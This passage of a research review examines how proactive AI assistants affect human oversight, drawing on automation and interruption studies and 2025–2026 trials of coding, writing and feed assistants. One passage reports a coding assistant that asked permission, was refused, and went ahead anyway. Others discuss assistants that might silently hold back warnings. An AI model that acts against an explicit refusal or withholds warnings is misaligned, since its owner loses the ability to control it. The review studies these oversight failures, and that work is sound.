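People therefore tended to perform better with more automation while it worked, and worse when it failed. The analysis calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not how large, so −0.34 doesn't show how much worse people became. The awareness results also varied more than their average suggests. Awareness fell with automation in five studies, showed no relation to it in four and rose in two. One of those two was Endsley's later work with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which people also rated their workload higher at the more automated levels.

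The trade-off looked much steeper in the six studies that went from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses or carries out an action. In those studies, tau was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six studies had people take over after a breakdown. A plausible explanation for the trade-off is that people remember better what they have worked out for themselves, so someone who still chooses the actions stays more aware of the situation.

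If that is right, some of the damage to oversight happens before an assistant goes from preparing payments to making them. An assistant that shows the owner an invoice beside the matching order leaves the choice to her, while one that hands her a finished transfer has already chosen, even though she still has to press the button. This explanation doesn't depend on who started the run, so a response-only agent could leave its owner just as uninvolved in the decision.

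Reliable automation makes mistakes easier to miss. In one of the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun review, participants using a highly automated route planner missed a mistake that came after a run of correct routes. Researchers call this complacency, and it is related to approval fatigue. Participants who did more of the planning themselves depended less on how reliable the planner was.

### Who changes the level of automation

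Designers have long hoped to get the benefits of automation without the loss of awareness by varying the level of automation during a task. The person changes the level in adaptable automation, while the system changes it in adaptive automation, for instance when the person's performance drops. Adaptive automation is therefore a form of machine initiative, in which the system changes how work is divided between itself and the person.

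Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments on the drone simulator that show how adaptive automation can go wrong. In the first, the system tracked each participant's performance on five types of task and raised or lowered the level of automation for one of them, image analysis. Participants did better than with a constant level, both on image analysis and on other tasks, and they preferred the adaptive version. But the system raised the level more often than it lowered it. Participants scored well at high levels because the automation was doing much of the work, so they rarely did badly enough for the system to lower it. The researchers then relaxed the criteria for lowering the level. Performance still improved, and participants spent more time at levels where complacency is less likely.

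The same ratchet could affect AI agents that gain permissions through good results. If an owner lets an assistant pay larger bills after a month without mistakes, she is relying on a record of the assistant's work, which is little evidence of whether she would catch an error. She would need to measure her own checking separately before a clean month could justify checking less.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting to the person. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared two groups, with 24 people in total. The automation level changed with performance in one group and with time in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. The changes alone may have kept people attentive, but the performance-based group went through significantly more of them, so the comparison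 is inconclusive. The researchers recommended a follow-up with more closely matched groups. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), which covered a wider set of experiments from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved task performance.

Another of the drone experiments directly compared adaptive automation with adaptable automation, in which participants chose the level of automation themselves. When they chose the level, participants did slightly better on a separate task of spotting changes but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps people involved and alert to the unexpected, but also gives them one more thing to manage. Of all the drone results, this comes closest to supporting the idea that the person, not the machine, should initiate, though the benefit was only a modest improvement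 in noticing changes.

Highly extraverted participants chose to let the automation act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose to give consent each time. An owner's choice between the two settings may depend on temperament as much as on the risk of the task. Giving people a choice does not always help, however. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it showed more about its workings, but that letting them choose how much it showed was no better than a fixed setting.

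People may also lose track of the level of automation if it changes often or differs between tasks. Participants in the drone simulator first assigned jobs to aircraft and then planned new routes. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was high and the other low. In a busier version of the experiment, people with mixed levels acted on wrong assumptions about which setting was in force. This is a problem for Horvitz's rule, because the user can't see the probability on which the agent's choice depends. Each choice may be the best one on its own, but the overall pattern becomes hard to predict. Rules such as "it does nothing until I ask" and "it never pays without my click" are at least easy to remember, and the second would still allow unprompted warnings.

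### Four ways to interrupt

An assistant that is allowed to contact its owner must also decide when to do so. *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu's lecture slides on interaction design, treats this decision as separate from the level of automation. Interrupting at a bad moment can do harm even when the message is important. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) recounts how an air traffic controller in Detroit interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a windshear warning. The crew never resumed the checklist, took off with the flaps wrongly set, and crashed.

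McFarlane compared four methods on 36 volunteers, most of them university students, who earned $20 for what the recruiting message described as something like a video game. They steered stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy, and had to bounce each one at three places to save them. Every trial lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 jumpers. It also contained 80 interruptions, each a small puzzle about matching a coloured shape. A puzzle hid the game completely while the game went on running behind it. All the volunteers tried all four methods, after about an hour of practice:

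- With **immediate** interruption, each puzzle appeared as soon as it arose.
- With **negotiated** interruption, a flash of 150 milliseconds announced the puzzle, and the player decided when to open it.
- With **mediated** interruption, the program counted the jumpers on the screen and held puzzles back while there were many, without telling the player.
- With **scheduled** interruption, the program saved up the puzzles and presented them every 25 seconds.

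| Method | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Puzzles done soonest, few left undone | Most puzzle errors, most switching between tasks |
| Negotiated | Most jumpers saved; the favourite of 17 players | Puzzles done late, more left undone |
| Mediated | Efficient play, few puzzles left undone | Interruptions hard to predict |
| Scheduled | Fewest switches, predictable | Fewest jumpers saved, puzzles late or undone |

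McFarlane recommended negotiation as the best general method, except where small delays matter, in which case immediate interruption is better. That is a large exception for oversight. Negotiation lets people choose when to respond, which protects their own work but leaves some messages waiting or unanswered. An unanswered message only delays an agent that is waiting for consent, but if the message warns of a payment that will go out in ten minutes, ignoring it amounts to approval. The best method therefore depends on what the agent will do before the person responds.

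Mediation, in which software judges when the person is free, resembles what many designers want from a proactive assistant. McFarlane cites an earlier researcher's objection that people who hand interruptions to a mediator must then supervise the mediator. His own mediator simply counted jumpers, so a more sophisticated one might do better. But it also kept players from knowing that anything was waiting. Similarly, if an assistant silently holds back a warning because its owner seems busy, she may not find out until the harm is done.

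Scheduled interruption probably did poorly partly because of the game. Each trial had 80 puzzles, so about seven piled up every 25 seconds, and the player had to clear them all while diplomats fell unseen. A daily summary avoids this problem because the reader's other work can wait. But like McFarlane's schedule, a summary delays information. It would suit a list of payments an assistant had prepared, but would do little about a payment that the bank could recall only within the hour.

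McFarlane also watched how people coped with a process that continued out of sight. Some seemed to follow the jumpers in their heads and took up the game at once when it reappeared. Others lost track of the hidden game and had to work out its state from scratch each time. A few of them believed that the scheduled trials had contained fewer jumpers, when the number was the same. These are observations and not measured effects, but anyone supervising a background agent is likely to have the same difficulty keeping track of it.

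In his questionnaires, players rated their anxiety, their motivation and the usefulness of individual methods from 0 to 10. These ratings were almost unrelated to how well they played, and none of the 567 correlations exceeded 0.5. Rankings matched performance better, as players tended to perform best with the method they ranked first. Asking people to compare two agents may therefore be more informative than asking how much control they feel they have over one.

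### The moment and the return

An interruption seems to be less unpleasant when it comes at a natural break in a task. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 students edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web while a full-screen news item interrupted them at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad one or a random one. A good moment might come just after a correction, and a bad one halfway through typing it. A fourth condition had no interruptions.

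Students' annoyance was 56% higher when the program interrupted at bad moments than at good ones. The paper's summary instead gives a 56% reduction from bad to good, which would be a considerably larger gap. Frustration was also higher at the bad moments, and students rated the program 43% more respectful when it interrupted at a good moment. Timing had no significant effect on how long they took over the main task or the news item, or on how quickly they returned to work, although the logs recorded only whole seconds and could have missed small differences. In the bad condition, a full-screen window also hid the video clip, which would be irritating in itself.

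These results concern the students' comfort. Adamczyk and Bailey did not report whether students answered the news questions more accurately when interrupted at good moments. Answering those questions was the part of the experiment most similar to judging an agent's proposal. The experimenter also watched each student's screen and triggered the interruptions by hand. Software would have to observe the person's work closely to recognise the same moments by itself.

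In *Notification, Disruption, and Memory* (2001), Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz sent people instant messages during computer tasks. People were more likely to forget what they were searching for when a message came early in the search than when it came late. The Detroit crew had a similar lapse, and an overseer who stops checking one payment to answer a question about another might too.

One of the drone experiments suggests a way to make switching easier. Operators moved between the cameras of two distant aircraft, either instantly or through a view that rose above the first aircraft and descended to the second. The slower transition took several seconds and led to better decisions about where to point the new camera, apparently because it showed people the surroundings first. The results also favoured letting the operator control part of the transition, though Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge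 that more time in the high view might have helped just as much. By analogy, an approval prompt might work better if it first showed the task the payment belongs to.

Sessions of an hour or two can't show how alerts affect a working week. In a field study, *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz logged people's use of programs and windows alongside incoming email and instant messages to trace how they suspended and resumed tasks. For *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), they recorded two weeks of office work and studied how people kept track of new email once their notifications stopped. The second study is relevant to response-only agents because an owner who receives no alerts may interrupt herself to check.

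### Applying the results to AI agents

The older machines had fixed functions. A flight computer has a limited set of modes, which pilots learn in training, yet the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment still failed to predict what it would do. A language-model agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed in advance, so people are likely to have more trouble foreseeing the extent of the actions they approve. We can't infer the size of this effect in an office from its size in a cockpit.

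Pilots have years of training and most owners of AI assistants have none, but this affects the comparison less than one might expect. Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and the trade-off did not depend on whether a study used experts. However, the students had practised one well-defined task shortly before the test, with a clear standard of success. An owner who asks an agent to tidy up the accounts may have no recent practice and no clear standard for judging the result.

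Another difference is that the automation in the meta-analysis broke down completely, so people knew they had to take over, and the experiments measured how well they did the job by hand. An agent that pays a forged invoice hasn't broken down, and its log will show an ordinary payment. The awareness measures are more relevant to this kind of error, because some of them counted people who followed wrong advice or failed to act when the automation gave no warning. But the figure for manual performance mainly applies to cases like an owner having to do the books herself after the assistant stops working.

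Some specialists doubt that such results apply even to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of automation levels based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They also agree with him that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments. The objection is at least as strong for a workshop, where the owner supervises an agent between customers and may go days without thinking about it.

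People overseeing AI agents also seem likely to approve what they haven't understood, lose track of work they no longer do, and forget tasks after an interruption, because these tendencies aren't specific to aircraft. The numbers from the experiments are much less likely to apply. McFarlane's players were interrupted every three or four seconds, while an assistant might send its owner five messages a day.

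Participants in the laboratory experiments were also at the controls while the machine worked. Designers of systems that act unless vetoed could therefore assume that somebody was there to object, but always-on agents also act when nobody is watching. If the workshop's assistant announces a payment at three in the morning and allows half an hour for a veto, the money leaves while the owner is asleep. An assistant that needed her consent would hold the payment until she responded.

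## Trials of AI assistants that offer help unasked

Since 2025, several research groups have compared, or come close to comparing, AI assistants that wait for a request with assistants that step in unasked. Participants wrote programs, solved puzzles, outlined stories and scrolled through social media, so a mistake by the assistant did them little harm. The trials provide a good deal of evidence about how unrequested help feels and when people accept it, but much less about whether people can control it.

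### Programming with an assistant that steps in

Pu, Xia and colleagues (*Assistance or Disruption?*, 2025) built Codellaborator, a programming assistant based on GPT-4, and tested three versions of it on 18 computer science students. Each student wrote three small Python programs, one with each version, and had up to 30 minutes per program.

- The **prompt-only** version replied to chat messages and to comments that the student typed in the code.
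- The **proactive** version also stepped in after certain events, such as when the student ran the program, finished a block of code, pasted in several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds. It could send a message or edit the code directly.
- The **proactive version with presence** behaved the same way but showed its own cursor moving through the file, with labels such as "Writing code...". It also attached conversations to particular lines of code.

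| Average result | Prompt-only | Proactive | Proactive with presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, as students rated it (1–7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the AI's actions, as students rated it (1–7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Seconds spent interpreting each AI response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Students dealt with each response faster when the assistant was proactive, but they didn't finish their programs significantly faster. They found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the prompt-only one. According to the paper's abstract, the signs of presence reduced disruption and improved awareness, but neither difference between the two proactive versions was statistically significant. The trial is weak evidence in favour of visible agents, but with only 18 students it could easily have missed a real benefit, so the lack of significance isn't evidence against them.

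The difference in interpretation time is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated 857 exchanges as independent, although they came from the same 18 people. It is also unclear what shorter interpretation times mean for oversight. Students may have needed less time because the help suited the moment, or they may have checked it less. One participant noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and half of the students came to rely on the AI to write code while they observed and reviewed.

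*Need Help?* (2025), a 65-person programming study by Valerie Chen and colleagues, found that a proactive chat assistant could improve both productivity and user experience. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Chen and colleagues note that earlier evaluations had used web-based editors and predefined tasks. They added a proactive feature to JetBrains' code editor Fleet, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their own projects.

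The feature offered suggestions about code quality at three points. Developers could engage by opening the suggestions, dismiss the notification or ignore it.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Engaged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved a finished set of changes) | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After the developer wrote an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
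| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One developer said the offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". The percentages stayed steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that interest did not wear off. But the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8 over the same period, so people who disliked the feature may have stopped contributing data.

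Developers in this trial also handled unrequested suggestions faster, in 45 seconds on average against 101 seconds for suggestions they had asked for. Much of the gap may come from what the suggestions contained. Example snippets, which developers would have to adapt, made up 42% of the requested suggestions but only 15% of the unrequested ones. Most of the other unrequested suggestions were patches ready to apply. The timing also ended only when a developer accepted or copied a suggestion, so the averages cover only suggestions that developers wanted and leave out how long they needed to recognise a bad one.

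Two-thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster. Only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The researchers did not collect any code, to protect participants' privacy, so it is unknown whether the code got better.

### How much control people felt they had

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) found no sign that people felt less in control when an assistant started the conversation. In their trial, 28 users of Chinese social media each browsed a feed in which about 80% of the posts came from two topics, such as food and fashion. For 14 of them, an assistant described the pattern in the feed and offered clickable choices, such as more travel posts or a surprise. The other 14 had a chat panel that displayed "How can I help you?" and waited.

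People whose assistant spoke first looked at 7.4 categories of content on average, against 4.1 for people whose assistant waited. They rated their control at 5.14 out of 7, against 4.89, a difference that was not significant. Xie and Qi call this "an important null result" and conclude that the AI's speaking first did not make users feel less in control. But each group had only 14 people, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from about half a point lower to one point higher, so the trial cannot exclude a modest loss of felt control.

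The assistant also took very little initiative. A button appeared after the user had scrolled past about 20 posts, and tapping it opened the conversation. The feed changed only after the user picked an option, and each refresh then changed 20 to 30% of the posts. Most people would probably feel in control of software like that. The two groups also had different interfaces, since one had a menu of options and the other an empty text box. Half of the people with the empty box didn't open the chat in the first five minutes, and several later said they hadn't known what to say. An assistant that offered the same menu but waited for the user to start might have done nearly as well.

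*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of starting the same AI help. The study recruited 66 people online to play Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside to let a red car leave the grid. One group of 22 could press a button to have the AI make a chosen number of moves. Another 22 set a timer before each puzzle, for example "make five moves if I do nothing for ten seconds". The remaining 22 had no help. Every player started each puzzle with $3, which fell by one cent a second and by five cents for each move the AI made, and received the average amount left as a bonus.

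The button and timer groups performed about equally well, and neither got significantly further through the puzzles than the group without help. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and the button group at 4.1, but the difference was significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often players had used help or for how far they had got. They ran 15 such adjusted comparisons across five groups of questions, and four favoured the timer. This evidence is suggestive at best, but the researchers state in the abstract, without qualification, that timer users saw the AI more positively.

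Of the features tested in these trials, the timer came closest to a standing instruction. Players decided in advance when the AI should act and how much it should do, and then it moved the pieces without asking again. They didn't report a loss of control, and several said they liked being able to choose when it would step in. However, they were watching the board the whole time and had an on-screen button to stop the AI. Someone who sets a similar rule for supplier payments and goes home isn't watching the AI and doesn't have a stop button at hand.

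The kind of help an assistant offers can also affect how much control people feel they have. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, put 30 people in pairs. One person in each pair outlined stories in two 45-minute sessions. The other secretly played the AI, choosing which of a language model's suggestions to send and when. In one session, the writer received suggested next sentences that they could add to the story with a click. In the other, the writer received questions and ideas that could not be inserted directly into the text.

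Writers reported significantly more autonomy and ownership when the assistant suggested ideas than when it suggested sentences, but also more mental effort and time pressure. The more suggestions they accepted in a session, the less autonomy they reported. Both versions sent suggestions unasked, so the experiment doesn't show whether writers would have had more autonomy with an assistant that waited to be asked than with either version. Yin and colleagues write that the proactive suggestions stimulated creativity in a way that non-proactive ones did not, but the experiment had no non-proactive version for comparison.

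People also wrote 1.2 times as fast just after a suggestion as in the session overall, and the researchers concluded that suggestions helped writers who were stuck. But the people playing the AI watched for frowns and long pauses before sending anything. A writer who has just paused is likely to speed up again anyway, so some of the gain may not have come from the suggestions.

### Threat and annoyance

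People can also take unrequested help as a sign that they aren't coping. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) tested this in two experiments in which American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. The workers rated how much the help made them question their competence ("self-threat") and said whether they would accept it.

In the first experiment, 761 people read about a colleague or ChatGPT either answering a request for help or offering help unasked. People found unrequested help more threatening from both. The effect was large for the colleague, whose average threat score rose from 1.83 for requested help to 2.83 for unrequested help. ChatGPT was already somewhat threatening when its help was requested, and its score rose less, from 2.37 to 2.70, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

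The second experiment tested offering help separately from simply giving it. Its 571 participants imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint that behaved in one of three ways.

| The imagined assistant | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Helped when asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered to help and waited for an answer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Sent a finished draft without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 |

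Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening than requested help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Harari and Amir conclude that asking "Would you like me to proceed?" may do little to reduce the threat, because the person has already taken the offer as a comment on their ability. Asking permission can still be useful, depending on what the assistant would otherwise do. The imagined assistant that didn't ask only attached a draft, which the worker could ignore. If it had emailed the presentation to the client, asking first would have made a large practical difference, whatever the effect on the worker's self-esteem.

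The participants were also reacting to a few sentences of text. The scripts differed in tone as well as initiative, with one assistant saying it "took the liberty" of helping. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help. The threat may have caused this, but the experiments did not vary threat independently of the kind of help. The experiments also recorded what people said they would do, and people often get used to software that irritated them at first.

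Annoyance was easier to see in a working system. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, in which several processes run at once. Every time the player connected two elements, PEARL compared the player's board with an expert's notes and earlier players' boards, then gave advice, with no minimum gap between messages.

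Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with an older tool that showed other players' solutions. At least five of them minimised or abandoned PEARL while playing. Their average frustration score was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the older tool. Four objected to the interruptions. One complained that PEARL gave feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates", and another received advice about an element that was no longer on the board.

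Several of the same players valued PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. Li and colleagues compare its failure to that of Clippy, the animated paperclip that volunteered advice in Microsoft Office, and recommend that such assistants wait for the player by default. But the trial compared PEARL with a different product, and some players also found PEARL's answers generic, so we can't tell from it how PEARL would have done if it had simply waited.

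### Why the results differ

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The best-received offers came when people had just finished something, such as a commit or a test run, which matches earlier research on interruptions. PEARL offered help in the middle of a sequence of moves. Codellaborator caused 18 disruptions while students were writing planned code, but only four during debugging, although debugging accounted for about a quarter of all exchanges. An offer that appears after a failed test is also more likely to be relevant, so these trials can't fully separate good timing from useful content.

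A pause is harder to interpret. Codellaborator treated 30 seconds of inactivity as a sign that a student might need help, but students said they were usually thinking and preferred to ask only after failing to solve the problem themselves. Players in the Rush Hour trial also received help after a pause, yet some praised the AI for stepping in when they were stuck. The tasks differed, and pausing in Rush Hour cost players money. But the players had also chosen how long a pause would trigger help, and knowing when the AI would step in may explain why some welcomed help that the students found intrusive.

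It also matters whether people can see what the assistant is doing. Students were least aware of Codellaborator's actions when it edited their code without showing a cursor. One found the collaboration chaotic because nothing showed which part of the code the AI had changed. A visible cursor has a drawback too, since four students found the assistant's presence distracting. It also helps only someone who is looking at the screen, so it is poorly suited to an agent that works overnight.

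The assistants also differed in what they could do without permission. The feed assistant, the story-writing assistant and the one in Fleet changed nothing until the user clicked. Codellaborator could edit code by itself, and the Rush Hour timer moved pieces under an instruction given in advance. PEARL drove players away even though it only gave advice, and the timer, which acted, was fairly popular. How often an assistant interrupts and whether people know when to expect it seem to affect their annoyance more than whether it suggests or acts. Whether it acts probably matters more for control, because people can ignore an irritating message but may not be able to reverse an action such as a payment.

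Some results also depend on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that offers help unasked compares well with an empty chat box but poorly with a popular visualisation tool. To isolate the effect of initiative, a trial would have to give both groups equally good help and an equally easy way to get it. The Rush Hour trial came closest to this and found similar performance and at most a modest difference in ratings.

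### Whether anyone caught a mistake

For each trial, the table gives the measure that came closest to one of the four oversight abilities.

| Trial | Closest measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, programming | Noticing: rated awareness. Undoing: interventions that students dismissed or reversed | Whether students kept faulty code or reversed good code |
| Kuo and colleagues, programming at work | Noticing: notifications ignored. Judging: time before accepting a suggestion | Whether the accepted suggestions were correct |
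| Luo and colleagues, puzzles | Judging: rated competence of the AI | Whether players would have spotted a bad move |
| Yin and colleagues, stories | Judging: suggestions accepted or rejected | Whether rejected suggestions were worse |
| Xie and Qi, feeds | None directly: rated control | Whether users could reverse a change to the feed |
| Harari and Amir, imagined help | None: rated threat and willingness | All four abilities |
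| Li and colleagues, game | None directly: interviews and a knowledge test | Whether players recognised wrong advice |

None of these seven trials counted how many of the assistant's errors people caught. Codellaborator's logs come closest. Of 398 unprompted interventions, students engaged with 212, ignored or failed to notice 138, and found 48 disruptive, dismissing or reversing what the AI had done. But the 48 don't separate students who reversed a bug from students who reversed a correct edit because it came at a bad moment. The 138 also combine messages that students saw and chose to skip with messages they never saw, so the total doesn't show how often students failed to notice the AI.

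The programs came with automatic tests, and students passed all of them in 50 of the 54 sessions. Passing the tests doesn't show that the students had checked the code, since a test can catch errors they would have missed. Some students worried that they no longer understood the code, and one thought this made it a security risk.

The AI in Rush Hour made no errors for players to catch, because it calculated the shortest solution from any position. Some players still wrongly distrusted it. Three in the timer group and five in the button group doubted that it was useful, and some of them called its moves random or pointless. One button user suspected it of choosing "incorrect moves on purpose". People who reject good moves because they can't follow the reasoning may be no better at rejecting bad ones, but the trial couldn't test this.

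Ratings of control are a poor substitute for these missing measurements. In the Codellaborator trial, they did not differ significantly between the versions, yet six students talked about losing control or relying too much on the AI. Another student said the assistant had asked which of them should write an import statement, which loads other code. The student answered, "No, I'll write it," and the assistant replied, "Great I'll do it", and wrote the line. The student told this as a funny example of how human the assistant seemed, but it was a failure of oversight because the assistant asked for permission, was refused and went ahead. On a questionnaire, the student could easily have rated the exchange as pleasant.

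People can also underestimate their control over an assistant. A story writer who accepts many suggestions may report little autonomy, even though they inserted each one with a click and could delete it later. Designers who rely on such ratings may add reassuring buttons to assistants that users can't stop, or remove useful suggestions from assistants that users can control.

A trial could plant known mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions and measure how many are caught. One group would ask for help and the other would receive it unasked, with the same mistakes in both. Researchers would record how many mistakes participants noticed, how soon they stopped the assistant and whether they restored the original. To distinguish reliably between catching 50% and 40% of the mistakes, the trial would need about 390 independent judgements of faulty suggestions in each group. By comparison,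 the 18 students who used Codellaborator saw 398 unprompted interventions in total, most of which were probably harmless.

### Letting people set the level of initiative

Because people disagree so much about unrequested help, many researchers propose letting users adjust it. Some developers in the Fleet trial wanted to call the assistant with a keyboard shortcut, while one wanted it to open the chat without asking. In interviews before the feed trial, nine of twelve people preferred an assistant that commented after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in one that waited for a button press, and thought one that commented after every refresh would be intrusive.

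Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose a mode for each task, such as help on request, suggestions first or more autonomous help. They also recommend letting people postpone suggestions and easily undo changes. The workshop owner might let an assistant tidy the calendar unasked but have it wait for her before changing a quotation she is proud of. Their result supports this distinction, because unrequested help should hurt most in work that people see as a test of their competence.

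*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) instead gives users one setting for what an assistant may perceive and another for how far it may take part. Perception matters in its own right because a multimodal assistant can take in images or sound as well as text. A single setting from passive to proactive would tie perception and participation together. With separate settings, a user could let the assistant read every invoice but only warn her about problems. She could also let it pay routine bills while keeping it out of her private mail. Turning down participation alone would make the assistant quieter without reducing what it learns about her.

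A setting helps only if people know about it and choose it sensibly. PEARL had a switch to turn off its unprompted messages, but the messages were on by default, and at least half the players minimised or abandoned the whole tool, losing explanations that some might have wanted later. Rush Hour players had to choose their timer settings before each puzzle, so nobody could overlook the choice.

Some assistants instead adjust how often they offer help. Each time a student ignored an offer of help made after a pause, Codellaborator waited 30 seconds longer before the next one. Some of the people playing the AI in the story trial sent fewer suggestions to writers who kept rejecting them. This is considerate when the suggestions are optional, but riskier when the assistant also gives warnings, because an owner who ignores ten trivial messages may teach it not to report a forged invoice. A designer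 could avoid this by letting the assistant adjust how often it offers help while the owner sets the rules for warnings.

How reliably a setting restricts the assistant depends on where the software enforces it. If the owner chooses "never edit without asking" and the program only passes this to the language model as an instruction, the model may still misread her answer, much as Codellaborator did with the import statement. If the program blocks the editing tool until she clicks to approve, a misunderstanding produces only an unwanted message. The two designs could look identical on the settings page, and she might feel equally in control with either.

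## What agents that wait fail to deliver

An owner who has the software block all unrequested actions gets a more predictable assistant, but some useful work arrives late or never gets done. The workshop owner can't ask about problems she hasn't noticed, such as the changed bank details. She may not remember until Friday to query a bill she could have queried on Tuesday. Even when she remembers in time, she has to stop what she is doing and explain what she wants.

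Unnoticed needs, late help and the effort of asking leave different kinds of evidence. A log of requests shows how much people ask, but not what they failed to ask about. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a way to detect late help in recordings of computer use. A language model looks for the earliest moment when a need was already apparent and important enough to justify an interruption, and uses the person's later chatbot use as evidence that the need was real. This works best for needs that people eventually notice. If the owner pays a forged invoice without suspicion, she never makes the later request that would reveal the need.

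### Scoring the decision to step in

Most researchers have instead measured how well an agent guesses when somebody needs help, which is easier to study. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built an early benchmark for this from records of people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks on a computer. After each event, a model either proposes a task or stays silent. It is right if it proposes something the user would accept or stays silent when the user needs nothing, and wrong if it misses a need or raises a false alarm.

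Suppose the workshop's assistant considers stepping in at 200 moments, 20 of which call for help. It steps in at 80% of those 20 and wrongly steps in at 10% of the other 180.

| | Help needed | Help not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant steps in | 16 | 18 |
| Assistant stays silent | 4 | 162 |

*ProEvent* (2026), another benchmark, reports the missed need rate and the false detection rate separately. But the mix of useful and useless interventions also depends on how often people need help. Suppose an assistant misses 20% of the moments when help is needed and intervenes in 10% of the moments when it isn't. If people need help in 100 of 200 moments, the assistant makes 80 useful interventions and 10 useless ones. If they need help in only 20, it makes 16 useful interventions and 18 useless ones.

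*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers first report the share of moments when help is needed, and warns against relying on accuracy when that share is small. The workshop's assistant makes the right choice 89% of the time, but an assistant that never spoke would be right 90% of the time.

The paper also recommends counting false alarms per hour. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues' desktop demo checks for something to do every 15 seconds by default. At that rate, it would check 200 moments in 50 minutes, and the owner would get a useless interruption about every three minutes. If the 200 moments were spread over a 40-hour week, she would get one roughly every two hours.

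Counting all 16 useful interventions as losses overstates what the owner would give up with a response-only assistant. Suppose she would have asked about half of the 20 needs herself, and the assistant catches 80% of each half. Eight interventions then deal with things she would have missed, and the other eight only bring help sooner or save her the trouble of asking. If the assistant has to wait, she loses both benefits but avoids the 18 false alarms. Most benchmarks don't record what people would have requested anyway, so they can't separate the two kinds of benefit.

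The best model on Lu and colleagues' benchmark scored 66.47% on F1, a measure that combines the share of needs caught with the share of proposals that users would accept. It missed no needs, but about half of its proposals were false alarms. To determine which proposals users would accept, the researchers used a second model that they had trained to imitate human judges. Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the test data helps explain how a model that made so many unwanted proposals could score highest. The human judges rejected every suggestion at only about 14% of the test events, so an agent lost little by making a suggestion every time.

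### Current models still step in too much

The models in that comparison date from 2024. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and payment apps. Each model saw events up to a certain point and could search files and databases. It then stayed silent, alerted the user, prepared something or carried out an action. These options roughly match grades 2 to 4 of initiative. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and accepted silence where it was the right choice.

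The annotators accepted 72.88% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.75% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. The best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 56.63%. Of the rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went too far.

Models that intervened more often were not reliably more helpful. Faced with the same moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 points in acceptable interventions but lost 21 points in acceptable silence. Some smaller models intervened too little. Qwen 3.8 27B intervened far more often than the older Qwen 3.5 9B, and annotators accepted more of its responses.

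These percentages don't predict how an assistant would do in an ordinary week. A language model wrote the scenarios, each around a planted need, and only one annotator judged each response. The test also reset before every decision, so no user could grow tired of repeated interruptions.

Oh and colleagues tested agents over seven to ten simulated days, with simulated users who reacted to what the agents did. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for finding useful work and doing it well. It was worse at judging whether to prepare that work, propose it or carry it out, and went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52.4% of cases.

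### Real developers and simulated ones

Simulated people may also be easier to interpret than real ones. In *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,246 professional developers for three days as they worked on their own projects. A language model then generated a simulated counterpart of the same length for each recording, based on the developer's background and experience.

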